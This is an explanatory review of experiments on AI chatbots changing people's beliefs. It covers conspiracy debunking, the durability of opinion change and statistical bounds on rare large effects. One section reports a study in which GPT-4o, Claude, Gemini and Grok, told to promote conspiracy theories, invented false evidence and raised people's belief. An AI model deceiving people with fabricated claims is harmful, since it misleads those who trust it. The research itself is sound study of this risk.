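Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested one explanation for why debunking usually fails. Believers in the same theory often rely on different evidence, so someone trying to talk them out of it rarely has the right counterarguments ready. By contrast, a language model can respond to almost any version of a theory.

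The Los Angeles Times describes the procedure in *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their...* (2024):

1. Participants rated their belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories.
2. They described a conspiracy theory that they found compelling and explained why they believed it. About 72% named one.
3. The AI summarized the theory in a short statement, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100.
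4. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of these people to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to persuade them that it was false. The other 40% talked with the AI about a neutral subject, such as whether cats are better than dogs.
5. After three rounds of conversation, everyone rated the statement again.

The debunking conversations averaged 8.4 minutes. One participant thought jet fuel doesn't burn hot enough to melt the steel in the World Trade Center. The AI replied that the fuel can reach 1,832 degrees Fahrenheit, hot enough for steel to lose its strength without melting. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged one misleading and the rest true.

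Belief in the chosen theory fell by 21% in the first experiment, compared with 1% in the control group. In the second, which asked about people's beliefs less directly, it fell by 19.4%, compared with 2.9%. These are percentages of the starting rating, so a rating of 80 that fell by a fifth would drop 16 points. Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots moved people who initially disagreed about British policy by a similar amount, 15.2 points. Conspiracy beliefs therefore seem to be about as movable as ordinary political views, which is surprising given their reputation for being hard to change.

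After the conversation, 27% of believers rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale. The researchers describe these people as having become uncertain, which is more accurate than MIT Sloan's "disavowed", because a drop from 55 to 45 would count. As the psychologist Robbie Sutton told the Los Angeles Times, most participants still believed their theory after hearing a good case against it.

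In 2026 *Science* warned readers about errors in the study. Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected the analysis in September 2026. It now includes 2,044 people with complete ratings, and the average fall in belief is still about 20%. The 27% figure comes from the original analysis, so the exact share may differ slightly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, for *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the main result in two independent experiments.

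People who considered the theory central to their worldview also changed their beliefs, though less than others did. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026), Hopkins, Costello and colleagues studied 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 US election. The strongest believers changed their beliefs the most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to change.

### Did the facts do the work?

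In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the debunking conversation. Belief still fell when participants knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, when they had to debate it, when its replies were concise, and when it provided information without otherwise trying to persuade. Only the version in which the AI tried to persuade people without giving any counterevidence had no detectable effect.

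Each version had only about 160 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Banning counterevidence also leaves an AI with little to say to someone who has just listed their evidence, a problem shared by Lin and colleagues' test of chatbots without facts. But these limitations do not easily explain why the version that only provided information succeeded. Its success suggests that relevant facts were enough to change people's minds without an effort to persuade them.

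A later version of the paper, *Just the Facts* (2026), reports that larger falls in belief were associated with factual argument rather than rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. This is a correlation, and it may have arisen because the AI had more facts to use against the weakest theories.

If the AI persuades people mainly with facts, equally good arguments could produce very large changes in some people and small ones in others. Someone whose belief depends mainly on one supposed fact might give up the belief once the AI rebuts that fact, while someone with a dozen separate reasons would still have eleven. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

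### Arguing in both directions

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 Americans, that tested whether an AI can talk people into a conspiracy theory as well as out of one. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, the AI was allowed to invent evidence for either side.

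Starting with uncertain people makes it easier to compare persuasion towards and away from belief. If the researchers had tried to persuade sceptics in one group and believers in the other, any difference in results could have come from the people instead of the arguments. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the chosen theories false.

| Experiment and model | People | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
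|---|---|---|---|
| 1. GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2. Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3. Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 818 | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 4. Claude Opus 4.6 | about 320 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| 4. Gemini 3 Pro | about 320 | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| 4. Grok 4 | about 320 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

All changes are in points on the 0 to 100 scale. The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to argue for the theories.

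In the first two experiments, the AI was about as effective at increasing belief in a conspiracy theory as at decreasing it. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. When told to argue for the conspiracy theory, the standard GPT-4o did so in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards. People didn't seem to notice that the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one.

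Making more false claims didn't reliably make the AI more persuasive. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Gemini made false claims 88.6% of the time and Claude 40.7%, yet Claude raised belief in the theories more than Gemini did.

### Similar averages, different tails

One participant in the second experiment began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o gave the participant made-up evidence, and their confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. A rating that changes this much in one session may reflect the latest argument more than a settled belief.

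For the first experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues drew exceedance curves, which show the share of people whose belief changed by at least a given amount. Among people who heard the case against their theory, 16% changed by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, even though the average changes in the two groups were similar.

If 16% of people lowered their belief in a conspiracy theory by at least 40 points, they account for at least 0.16 × 40 = 6.4 points of the 12.1-point average drop, or more than half. Belief among the other 84% fell by at most about 7 points on average. When the AI argued for the theory, people whose belief rose by at least 40 points account for at least 2.8 points of the 13.6-point average rise, or at least about a fifth.

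The researchers think the case for a conspiracy theory convinced many people that it might have some merit, while the case against it led a smaller number to abandon it. They suggest that the truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of belief. The scale could explain part of the difference, because participants began at 55 on average and so had 55 points to fall but only 45 to rise. Comparing only people who began at exactly 50 would remove this imbalance. The researchers also made the comparison after seeing the results, although they found the same pattern in the fourth experiment.

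Part of any large before-and-after change is measurement noise. People misread questions, drag a slider carelessly or give a different answer because they are unsure what they think. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined ratings from visitors to a public version of the conspiracy-debunking chatbot. Changes in their ratings ranged from a fall of 100 points to a rise of 100, and 17% of visitors were more certain of their theory afterward. Some of them may have reacted against the AI, but others were probably joking or clicking at random. The visitors chose to use the site, so their answers are likely to be noisier than those of carefully screened participants, and there was no control group for comparison.

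Noise is a bigger problem for tails than for averages, because random errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average but still look like large individual changes. None of the four experiments had a control group that discussed an unrelated subject. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues left one out because control groups in earlier studies had hardly changed on average. This supports trusting their averages, but it doesn't show how many uncertain people would have moved 40 points after an unrelated conversation. Some of the 16% probably would have. Noise alone is a less convincing explanation for the difference between 16% and 7%, since it should affect both groups.

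The exceedance curves are also not very informative about very rare effects. Each group in the first experiment had about 550 people, so a reaction that occurs in one person in 10,000 would almost certainly not have appeared.

Some of the variation between people was predictable. The researchers used a machine-learning method to estimate how the gap between the two instructions' effects varied across different kinds of people. The gap was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter and 39.1 for the most movable. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, while frequent AI users moved less. Political views, religiosity and age made no clear difference. These results are better evidence of real differences in persuadability than the raw changes, because they compare groups defined by characteristics measured before the conversation. But they are averages over many people, so they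 can't identify a few individuals who are extraordinarily easy to persuade.

### What limits the harm

When GPT-4o argued for a conspiracy theory, telling it to use only accurate claims cut the average rise in belief to 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than in the first experiment. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell to 5.9%, from 22.8% in the second experiment. The instruction barely changed the debunking effect.

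With this instruction, GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory as assigned in 14.8% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. In the rest, the overall average implies that belief rose by nearly 8 points. Even when it mostly told the truth, GPT-4o could mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which a system that checks claims one at a time would miss.

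Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited participants for each experiment separately, so the comparison between experiments isn't randomized. For example, the third group was about 11 years younger on average than the first two. But the debunking effect was similar in all three, which makes it less likely that differences between the groups explain the smaller rise in belief. A more serious limitation is that the instruction protects people only if whoever runs the AI includes it.

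Corrections reversed the increase in belief on average. After hearing the case for a conspiracy theory, participants learned that the AI might have lied to them. They then talked with another copy of GPT-4o, which had access to the earlier conversation and rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

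This was an unusually favourable test of correction. The correction came immediately, from a system that had the first AI's exact words and instructions. People misled outside an experiment may never find out, or may hear only a general warning. The average also doesn't show whether a few people kept their new belief, and they would matter most for a lasting tail effect.

Newer models can have much stronger safeguards than GPT-4o. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote the conspiracy theory, it tried to do so in only 21.4% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by an average of 14.0 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, so resistance like GPT-5.2's depends on developers' choices and doesn't come automatically with a more capable model.

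The fourth experiment also tested whether people would spread their new beliefs. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share each one. The researchers didn't publish the posts. Among participants who heard the case against their theory, the proportion who said they would probably share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who said they would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points.

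Arguing for the theory had much less effect on what people would post. The share who would post in support rose by 8.8 percentage points after conversations with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they publish than about what they privately suspect, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. But the estimates for Claude and Grok narrowly missed significance, and an increase of that size would mean about one more person in 12 willing to spread the theory. A mock post also reaches nobody and has no consequences for the person writing it, so it is weak evidence about the few people who would take more serious action.

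### Conspiracy theories about events still unfolding

Most of the theories in these experiments are years or decades old, so a model can draw on a large body of work debunking them. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy beliefs about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. Their main analyses included 472 people with conspiratorial views about the assassination attempt and 1,042 with such views about Kirk's killing.

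Half the participants talked with a Google Gemini model instructed to reduce their belief. A quarter read a list of 15 verified facts about the event, and a quarter talked with the AI about cats and dogs. Compared with the conversation about cats and dogs, the debunking conversation reduced belief in people's own theories by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death. The list of facts reduced it by only about 1 point in each case.

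The advantage over the list suggests that giving people correct information isn't always enough. The AI could choose facts relevant to each person's theory and answer objections, but it also held people's attention for about seven minutes, which may have helped. After the Trump shooting, when investigators had published almost nothing about the gunman's motive, the AI relied less on facts than it did in conversations about older theories. It spent more time asking questions, recommending reliable sources and pointing out that missing information isn't proof of a plot.

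A 7-point fall is smaller than the typical fall in the 2024 study. The AI had less evidence to work with, but these participants also began with weaker beliefs, averaging about 64 across the study's measures. The AI's knowledge could also be out of date, and in 34 conversations about Kirk it wrongly told people that nobody had murdered him.

The researchers found suggestive evidence that some of the change carried over to beliefs about later events. They didn't report how many people changed their minds completely or test whether an AI could make conspiracy theories about a new event more popular. Promoting a new theory may be easier than promoting an old one, since both sides have little reliable information and people haven't yet settled on an explanation.

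The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, which the debunking conversation didn't detectably change. Average support was only about 12 out of 100 in both the debunking and cats-and-dogs groups, so most people had little room to become less supportive. A change in the few who strongly supported violence would barely have moved the average.

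## How long do the changes last?

Most of the opinion change from a conversation with an AI fades, at a rate that depends on the subject. In the one experiment that followed up on conspiracy beliefs, belief was as low two months after a debunking conversation as it was minutes after. The effect on opinions about British policy shrank by more than half within a month, and most of the rest disappeared within ten months.

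### Measuring what is left

To measure persistence, researchers ask participants the same question weeks or months later and again compare the persuaded group with the control group. They divide the later effect by the immediate one to get the share that persisted, so an effect that shrinks from 10 points to 4 has a persistence of 40%.

Some participants don't answer the follow-up survey, which can bias the result. If people who regret changing their minds are less likely to respond, the effect will look more durable than it was. Researchers usually check for this as they do for dropouts during an experiment, by filling in each missing answer with the person's original rating. This is a cautious assumption but not the worst case, because some of the people who didn't respond could have ended up further from the AI's position than they began.

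The share of an effect that lasts is also unreliable when the immediate effect is small. In the US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the chatbots' effect on the proportion of people choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points at first, and more than a month later it was still 3.0. The effect on the proportion choosing Trump fell from 2.2 points to 0.04. Chance could easily explain why nearly all of the first effect seems to have lasted and almost none of the second, because each follow-up estimate has a confidence interval about 5 points wide.

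Lin and colleagues based their main persistence figure on individual changes. On average, 34% of a person's immediate change in candidate preference remained at follow-up, with a 95% interval from 23% to 44%. The figure fell to 25% when they assumed that the 16% of people who didn't return had gone back to their original preferences. Their simulations suggest that measuring individual changes detects persistence more often than comparing the groups does.

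However, the method can find a lasting effect where there was no persuasion. Suppose someone whose real preference is 60 carelessly answers 50 at the start, then answers 60 after the conversation and again a month later. The calculation counts this as a 10-point change that lasted completely. Adjusting for the first rating doesn't fully solve this problem. Lin and colleagues argue that little else could have changed people's views in the eight minutes between the first two ratings, but that doesn't rule out careless answers, and their simulations included random error only in the final rating. When they compared the groups directly, they found that 26% of the effect remained, which was not distinguishable from zero. The estimate of "about a third" is therefore probably too high and stated too confidently.

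### The results side by side

| What the researchers measured | Time since conversation | People | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a chosen conspiracy theory | 2 months | 774, of whom 86% returned | 16.8 points | No detectable decay |
| UK policy opinions, GPT-4o | 1 month | Two sets of GPT-4o conversations | About 10 points | 36% and 42% |
| US candidate preference | Over 1 month | 2,306, of whom 84% returned | 2.9 points | 26%, not distinguishable from zero |
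| UK policy opinions, newer AI models | 5 to 10 months | 2,782 returned, across all groups | 12.9 points | 14% (1.9 points, interval 0.4 to 3.3) |
| UK policy opinions, human persuaders | 5 to 10 months | Same survey | 7.3 points | 5% (0.4 points, interval −1.1 to 1.9) |

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) followed up only the first of its two main experiments. Average belief changed by 0.03 points between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. When the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points. These figures predate the correction of the study's data, but the corrected release still reports an effect at two months.

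The one-month figures for British policy come from Hackenburg and colleagues' large study of 19 models. Both are clearly different from zero (P < 0.001) and imply that roughly 4 points of opinion change remained.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted the people who had talked with AI systems or expert human persuaders. About 69% of those in the three policy experiments answered, after a median of ten months. The AI's effect was small but still detectable, and 1.5 points larger than the human persuaders' effect (interval 0.5 to 2.4). Return rates were similar in the AI and human groups, and the AI's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for dropouts. They had not preregistered the follow-up.

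The AI retained 14% of its original effect and the human persuaders retained 5%, but the true shares could be equal. The interval for the human persuaders runs from below zero to about a quarter of their original effect, so these figures don't show that AI persuasion is more durable than human persuasion. The AI's remaining lead may just reflect its larger initial effect.

The same follow-up gave participants in the fundraising experiment a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate. About four and a half months after the conversation, neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's original lead of 14.7p had fallen to 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p.

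One small study suggests that changes in moral judgement may last at least two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong discussed some moral scenarios with a persuasive chatbot and others with a neutral one. Forty-seven returned after 14 to 16 days. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating of an act's immorality fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and was 6.8 at the follow-up.

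Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over time, but the change between the second and third ratings could easily be due to chance. The result is also hard to interpret because the chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below, so the usual drift of extreme ratings toward the middle would look like persuasion. The neutral scenarios had average ratings near the middle, where this drift would mostly cancel out. The researchers report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a result from 47 people needs a larger replication.

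### Why did conspiracy beliefs hold when policy opinions faded?

Costello and colleagues suggest the effect lasted because people thought carefully about the AI's arguments, since earlier psychological research had linked careful thinking to lasting change. That can't be the whole explanation, because the British policy conversations were also full of facts and arguments, and their effects faded.

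A conspiracy belief may be easier to change permanently than a policy opinion because it is a specific claim about what happened. Someone who learns that burning jet fuel can weaken steel has lost a reason for believing that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, and may never regain it. An opinion about public sector pay depends on many considerations, and a conversation may only bring some of them to mind for a while.

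The evidence doesn't fit a simple division between specific beliefs and general attitudes, though. The debunking conversations also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that the AI hadn't discussed. For theories that participants had believed beforehand, belief was about 6.1 points lower in the treatment group than in the control group after the conversation and 5.3 points lower two months later, so most of this broader change lasted too. Kalla and Broockman's canvassers also reduced hostile attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants for at least four months.

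In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) tested an even more general attitude. They randomly assigned 400 people to a conversation about recognizing that one's beliefs may be wrong, or to an unrelated one. The first group's humility scores rose by 0.19 points more than the second group's on a seven-point scale, and the difference was the same after 14 days. Two weeks is a short follow-up, and the estimate is imprecise enough that about half the effect could have faded by then. Participants may also have learned which answers sound humble. Still, the result doesn't suggest that changes in general attitudes must fade quickly.

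Changes may also last longer when people hear fewer counterarguments afterwards. Someone persuaded about immigration or a presidential candidate will keep hearing the other side from the news, friends and campaigns, while someone who has given up a theory about the moon landing may rarely hear a new argument for it. If they check the AI's claims, they will usually find them to be true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a rebuttal can undo a new belief, but their test favoured correction too much to show that ordinary disagreement is why changes in policy opinions fade.

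Lin and colleagues ran a limited test of this idea in a supplementary analysis. At the follow-up, they asked people how much attention they had been paying to election news, from 0 to 100. If competing messages wear down the effect, people who followed the news closely should have kept less of it. The estimate for candidate preference is in that direction, and implies that the share of the change that lasted was roughly 30 percentage points lower for the most attentive people than for those who paid no attention. But the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the test doesn't settle the question.

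Personal relevance is a weaker explanation. Participants in the conspiracy study discussed a theory of their own choosing, whereas the British participants were assigned a policy issue at random. People may remember a conversation better when it concerns something they care about. But the American voters in the presidential election study also chose what to discuss, and their changes seem to have faded much like the British ones.

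Continued exposure to the other side seems the most plausible of these explanations, but nobody has tested it directly. Researchers could persuade people about one policy, then randomly assign some of them to receive opposing arguments over the following month. They could also compare how long the changes last for conspiracy theories that politicians and influencers still promote and for ones that have largely dropped out of public debate.

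### The rate of decay is not constant

In the British results, effects did not keep shrinking at the rate measured over the first month. If each month preserved 42% of an effect, which is the higher of the two one-month figures, only 1.3% would remain after five months and 0.02% after ten. The 12.9-point effect in the study of expert persuaders would shrink to less than 0.2 points after five months, the shortest delay in the follow-up. The measured effect was 1.9 points, and its uncertainty interval excludes anything below 0.4.

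A constant rate of decline also fails when worked backward from the ten-month result. For 14% to remain after ten months, about 82% would have to remain from each month to the next, roughly twice what Hackenburg and colleagues found after one month. The two studies used different models, and the later one had longer conversations, so the comparison is rough. But both measured British policy opinions on the same scale, and the mismatch is large. Opinions probably fall back quickly at first and much more slowly afterward.

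A curve of this shape could arise because everyone's change fades quickly and then levels off, or because most people soon return to their old view while a minority keep the new one. These two patterns have very different implications for rare, very large effects.

### Who keeps the change?

Suppose a conversation moves 300 people by 9 points each, and a third of the average effect remains later. All 300 may still be 3 points from where they started, or 100 may have kept all 9 points while the other 200 kept nothing. The average is 3 points either way. Someone who moved 60 points would end up 20 points from their original view in the first case, but would have a one-in-three chance of staying 60 points away in the second.

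Persistence may also depend on how far someone moved. A person who abandons a belief completely may stop looking for material that supports it, or tell friends about the change, and either would help the change last. But a very large measured change is also more likely to come partly from a careless answer or a passing reaction to the latest argument, and that part won't last. Researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities using only an average persistence figure.

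The average limits how common lasting extreme changes can be. If no one ended up further from the AI's position than they would have been without the conversation, an average effect of 1.9 points means that at most about 3% of conversations left someone 60 points closer to it. At the top of the interval, 3.3 points, the limit is 5.5%. These limits are far too loose to rule out rare, very large effects.

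Researchers have found few clues about who keeps a change. Lin and colleagues looked at how closely people followed the news and asked them to describe what they recalled of the conversation. Those who remembered something kept an estimated 17 percentage points more of their change in candidate preference, but the interval runs from 5 points less to 40 points more. The clearest result was that Harris supporters who followed the news closely kept slightly more of the increase in their stated likelihood of voting. With so many comparisons, that could easily be chance. All these estimates use the individual-change method, so careless answers can distort them.

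None of these studies reported separately on the people who had moved furthest. Lin and colleagues' method comes closest because it uses each person's change. But it fits a single straight line, which assumes that people who moved 40 points keep the same share of their change, on average, as people who moved 4. Mahjabin and Baten plotted individual changes immediately and at two weeks, but those plots don't show whether the same people were at the extremes each time.

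To test whether very large changes last, researchers could compare the share of people in the treatment and control groups who are at least 40 points from their original rating at follow-up. Re-contacting only the people with the largest changes would not be enough, because some of them would have given a mistaken answer, so the average change would shrink at the next survey even if every real change had lasted. The public data from the conspiracy study include ratings before the conversation, immediately afterward, at 10 days and at two months, so researchers could already make this comparison for about 700 people, though that is too few to reveal very rare changes.

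Fading also offers less protection against rare consequences than against rare beliefs, because people can act before the effect fades. The donation experiment found no effect on a second decision months later, but people had already given real money on the day. If someone casts a deciding vote or commits an act of violence soon after a conversation, it matters little whether they would have changed their mind back by the following month.

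## Could an average hide a few people who were moved very far?

An average effect could hide a few people whose beliefs the AI overturned, no matter how many people took part in the experiment. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by using data besides the average, especially the ratings people gave before the conversation. But even the largest experiments are too small to reveal reactions that occur in one person in 100,000.

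### Different people, same result

The effect on a person is Y₁ − Y₀, their rating with the conversation minus their rating without it. An experiment shows the distribution of Y₁ in the treatment group and of Y₀ in the control group, but not which Y₁ goes with which Y₀. The share of people who moved a long way depends on that pairing, but the average effect doesn't, because the mean of Y₁ − Y₀ equals the mean of Y₁ minus the mean of Y₀.

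A yes-or-no question is the simplest case. Suppose 60% of people support a policy after talking with a chatbot, compared with 50% of a control group. The chatbot may have won over some people who would otherwise have opposed the policy and turned others against it who would have supported it. All three columns below match these percentages.

| | Fewest changes | In between | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
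| Support the policy either way | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Won over by the conversation | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Put off by the conversation | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Oppose the policy either way | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Total support with the conversation | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total support without it | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The share of people won over must exceed the share put off by 10 percentage points, but the share won over could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. A larger sample would measure the 60% and the 50% more precisely, but it would not narrow that range.

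Economists met this problem when they evaluated social programmes. In *Making The Most Out Of Programme Evaluations and Social Experiments*, Heckman, Smith and Clements (1997) found that people's responses to programmes varied substantially, but the standard mathematical limits on that variation were "not very informative". In an earlier version, *Making the Most Out Of Social Experiments*, Clements, Heckman and Smith (1994) analyzed the earnings and employment of women in a job-training experiment. To get plausible results, they had to assume that a person's outcomes with and without the programme were closely linked, so that those who would do well without it would also tend to do well with it.

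That assumption is riskier for persuasion. In its strictest form, it means that everyone keeps the same rank, so the strongest opponent without the conversation would also be the strongest opponent after it. Someone whom the AI moved from 5 to 90 would overtake most other people, so assuming fixed ranks rules out the extreme effects that the search is meant to find.

### Limits on how many people moved far

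Similar limits exist for ratings on a scale. Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, restate and correct a widely used version that Fan and Park published in 2010. For the share of people whom the conversation moved up by at least *d* points, limits of this kind are:

- **At least** P(Y₁ ≥ *y* + *d*) − P(Y₀ > *y*), using whichever rating *y* makes this largest, or zero if it is never positive.
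- **At most** P(Y₁ ≥ *y* + *d*) + P(Y₀ < *y*), using whichever rating *y* makes this smallest.

P is the share of people in the relevant group. The lower limit holds because, if more people finish at or above *y* + *d* with the conversation than would finish above *y* without it, some of them must have moved up by at least *d*.

Zhang and Richardson give an example with a scale of 0, 1 and 2, in which the treatment lowers scores. Without treatment, 50% of people score 2. With treatment, 70% score 0. Only 50% would have scored below 2 without treatment, so at least 20% must have fallen from 2 to 0. Fan and Park's original formula gives a lower limit of zero for this share, because it doesn't properly handle outcomes where many people give exactly the same answer. Such ties are often found in opinion ratings. In Lin and colleagues' US election experiment, at least half of Trump's supporters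 began by rating their likelihood of voting at exactly 100.

With effects of the size found in persuasion experiments, these limits can be very wide. Suppose final ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups, and average 50 without the conversation and 59.4 with it. The share of people who moved at least 40 points toward the AI's position could then be anywhere from zero to 44%. The upper figure is far-fetched, since the other 56% would have to move at least 15 points away from that position on average, but it is consistent with both sets of final ratings. Real data can also leave a wide range. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a field experiment on loan repayments, used Fan and Park's method and could only place the share of borrowers who benefited between 28% and 96%.

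### First ratings narrow the range

Persuasion researchers usually ask people's opinion before trying to change it, which gives them an advantage over many other experimenters. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) notes, Fan and Park showed that using characteristics measured beforehand can tighten the limits and never loosens them.

The example with 60% and 50% support shows how much this can help. Suppose half the participants initially supported the policy and half opposed it, and the final results for each half are as follows.

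| Initial view | Support without conversation | Support with conversation | Possible share won over | Possible share put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 96% | 98% | 2% to 4% | 0% to 2% |
| Opponents | 4% | 22% | 18% to 22% | 0% to 4% |
| Everyone | 50% | 60% | 10% to 13% | 0% to 3% |

The overall result is unchanged, but the share of people won over must now be between 10% and 13%, whereas before it could have been as high as 50%. Few people in the control group changed their answer, which mostly rules out large movements in opposite directions.

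A rough version of this calculation is possible for Lin and colleagues' US experiment, where first ratings predicted final ratings unusually well. The published standard error implies that final ratings had a standard deviation of only about 10.5 points around the prediction. If those deviations follow a bell curve, at most about 8% of people would have ended 40 or more points closer to Trump after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot than after talking with the pro-Harris one. Without that assumption, the limit is roughly a quarter. The experiment is therefore good evidence against very large effects on most American voters, but it does not show whether there were large effects on a substantial minority or on nobody at all.

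### Comparing the spread of the two groups

A conversation that moves everyone by the same amount shifts the treatment group's ratings without spreading them out, but one that moves a few people much further than the rest will usually spread them out too.

In the earlier example, one person in five moves 47 points and the others don't move, so the standard deviation of the individual effects is 47 × √(0.2 × 0.8), or about 19 points. If the control group's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 and the people who moved are a random selection, the treatment group's ratings will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 18.8²), or about 27. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would typically change either group's standard deviation by only about half a point, so the difference would be easy to see.

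The test can fail when the people who move aren't a random selection. The general formula is:

Var(Y₁) = Var(Y₀) + Var(Y₁ − Y₀) + 2 Cov(Y₀, Y₁ − Y₀)

Var is the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Cov is the covariance, which is negative when people who would otherwise have given low ratings move up the most. This is likely here because opponents have more room to move up. An opponent who goes from 10 to 57 ends up near the middle of the scale, and enough such people could make the treatment group less spread out than the control group, so it is better to compare people who gave similar first ratings. Even then, equal spreads don't prove that everyone moved by the same amount, although a difference in spread does prove that individual effects vary.

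The test is also poor at finding rare effects. If one person in 1,000 moves 80 points and no one else moves, the standard deviation rises only from 20 to about 20.16. Researchers would need more than 60,000 people in each group for that increase to be twice its standard error.

For rare effects, it makes more sense to take the share of people who end up far from their first rating and subtract the same share in the control group. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, 16% and 7% of people moved at least 40 points, but this subtraction isn't possible because the experiment had no control group.

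### Extreme results that are mostly noise

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see large effects where there are none. This is easy when they divide a big experiment into many small parts and look for the largest result.

Hackenburg and colleagues spread most of their conversations across 697 political issues, which made their overall average more general but left few people discussing any one issue. Suppose an issue has 60 people who talked with the AI and four in the control group, and that individual changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 17 points. The standard error of the effect on that issue is:

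√(17² ÷ 60 + 17² ÷ 4) ≈ 8.8 points

Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the four people in the control group, so adding more conversations would barely reduce it. If 700 issues like this one all had a true effect of 9.4 points, the highest estimate would typically be about 37 points and the lowest about −18, purely by chance. The conversations would seem to have backfired on about one issue in seven. A list of the "most persuadable" issues would mainly contain those with an unusual control group.

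Lin and colleagues broke down their Canadian and Polish results by the policy each person chose to discuss, and combined all topics with fewer than 30 participants. This avoids estimates from the smallest groups, but an estimate from 30 people is still imprecise. In the Canadian data, a topic with 15 people assigned to each chatbot would have a standard error of roughly 6.5 points, compared with an effect of 10 points across all topics.

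To separate real differences from noise, researchers can check whether the same issues stand out in a new sample. They can also use a statistical model that pulls each small group's estimate toward the overall average, pulling less certain estimates more strongly.

### Searching for the people who move most

Some researchers have looked for types of people who are unusually easy to persuade. Lin and colleagues used causal forests, a machine-learning method that works in several steps:

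1. The researchers set aside part of the data for testing.
2. In the remaining data, the method builds a decision tree. It divides people by one characteristic at a time, such as above or below a certain age, and chooses divisions that make the chatbots' effect as different as possible between the resulting groups.
3. It builds many such trees from different random parts of the data and combines them, because any one tree may follow accidental patterns.
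4. The researchers estimate the effects for different kinds of people in the data they set aside, which guards against mistaking those accidental patterns for real ones.

The method considered 19 characteristics in Canada and 18 in Poland, including age, income, education, belief in God, political views and everyday use of AI. The researchers ranked them by how often the trees split people on each one, weighting each split by its level in the tree. Trust in AI ranked first in Canada, where the chatbots had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more. Age ranked first in Poland, where the chatbots had a smaller effect on older people.

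Lin and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and the different rankings are another reason for caution. The evidence is stronger for trust than for age, because Costello and colleagues also found that people who trusted AI moved further in their conspiracy experiments, while age made no clear difference there. Neither study randomly assigned trust, though, so it may only accompany some other trait that makes people easier to persuade.

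These estimates, like Hackenburg and colleagues' figure of about 26 points for initial opponents in the most persuasive conditions, are still averages. A causal forest could detect that 25-year-olds who trust AI move twice as far as everyone else, but it could detect one extraordinarily susceptible person in 1,000 only if such people shared a trait the researchers had measured and the sample included enough of them to form a group.

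### What the scale can't register

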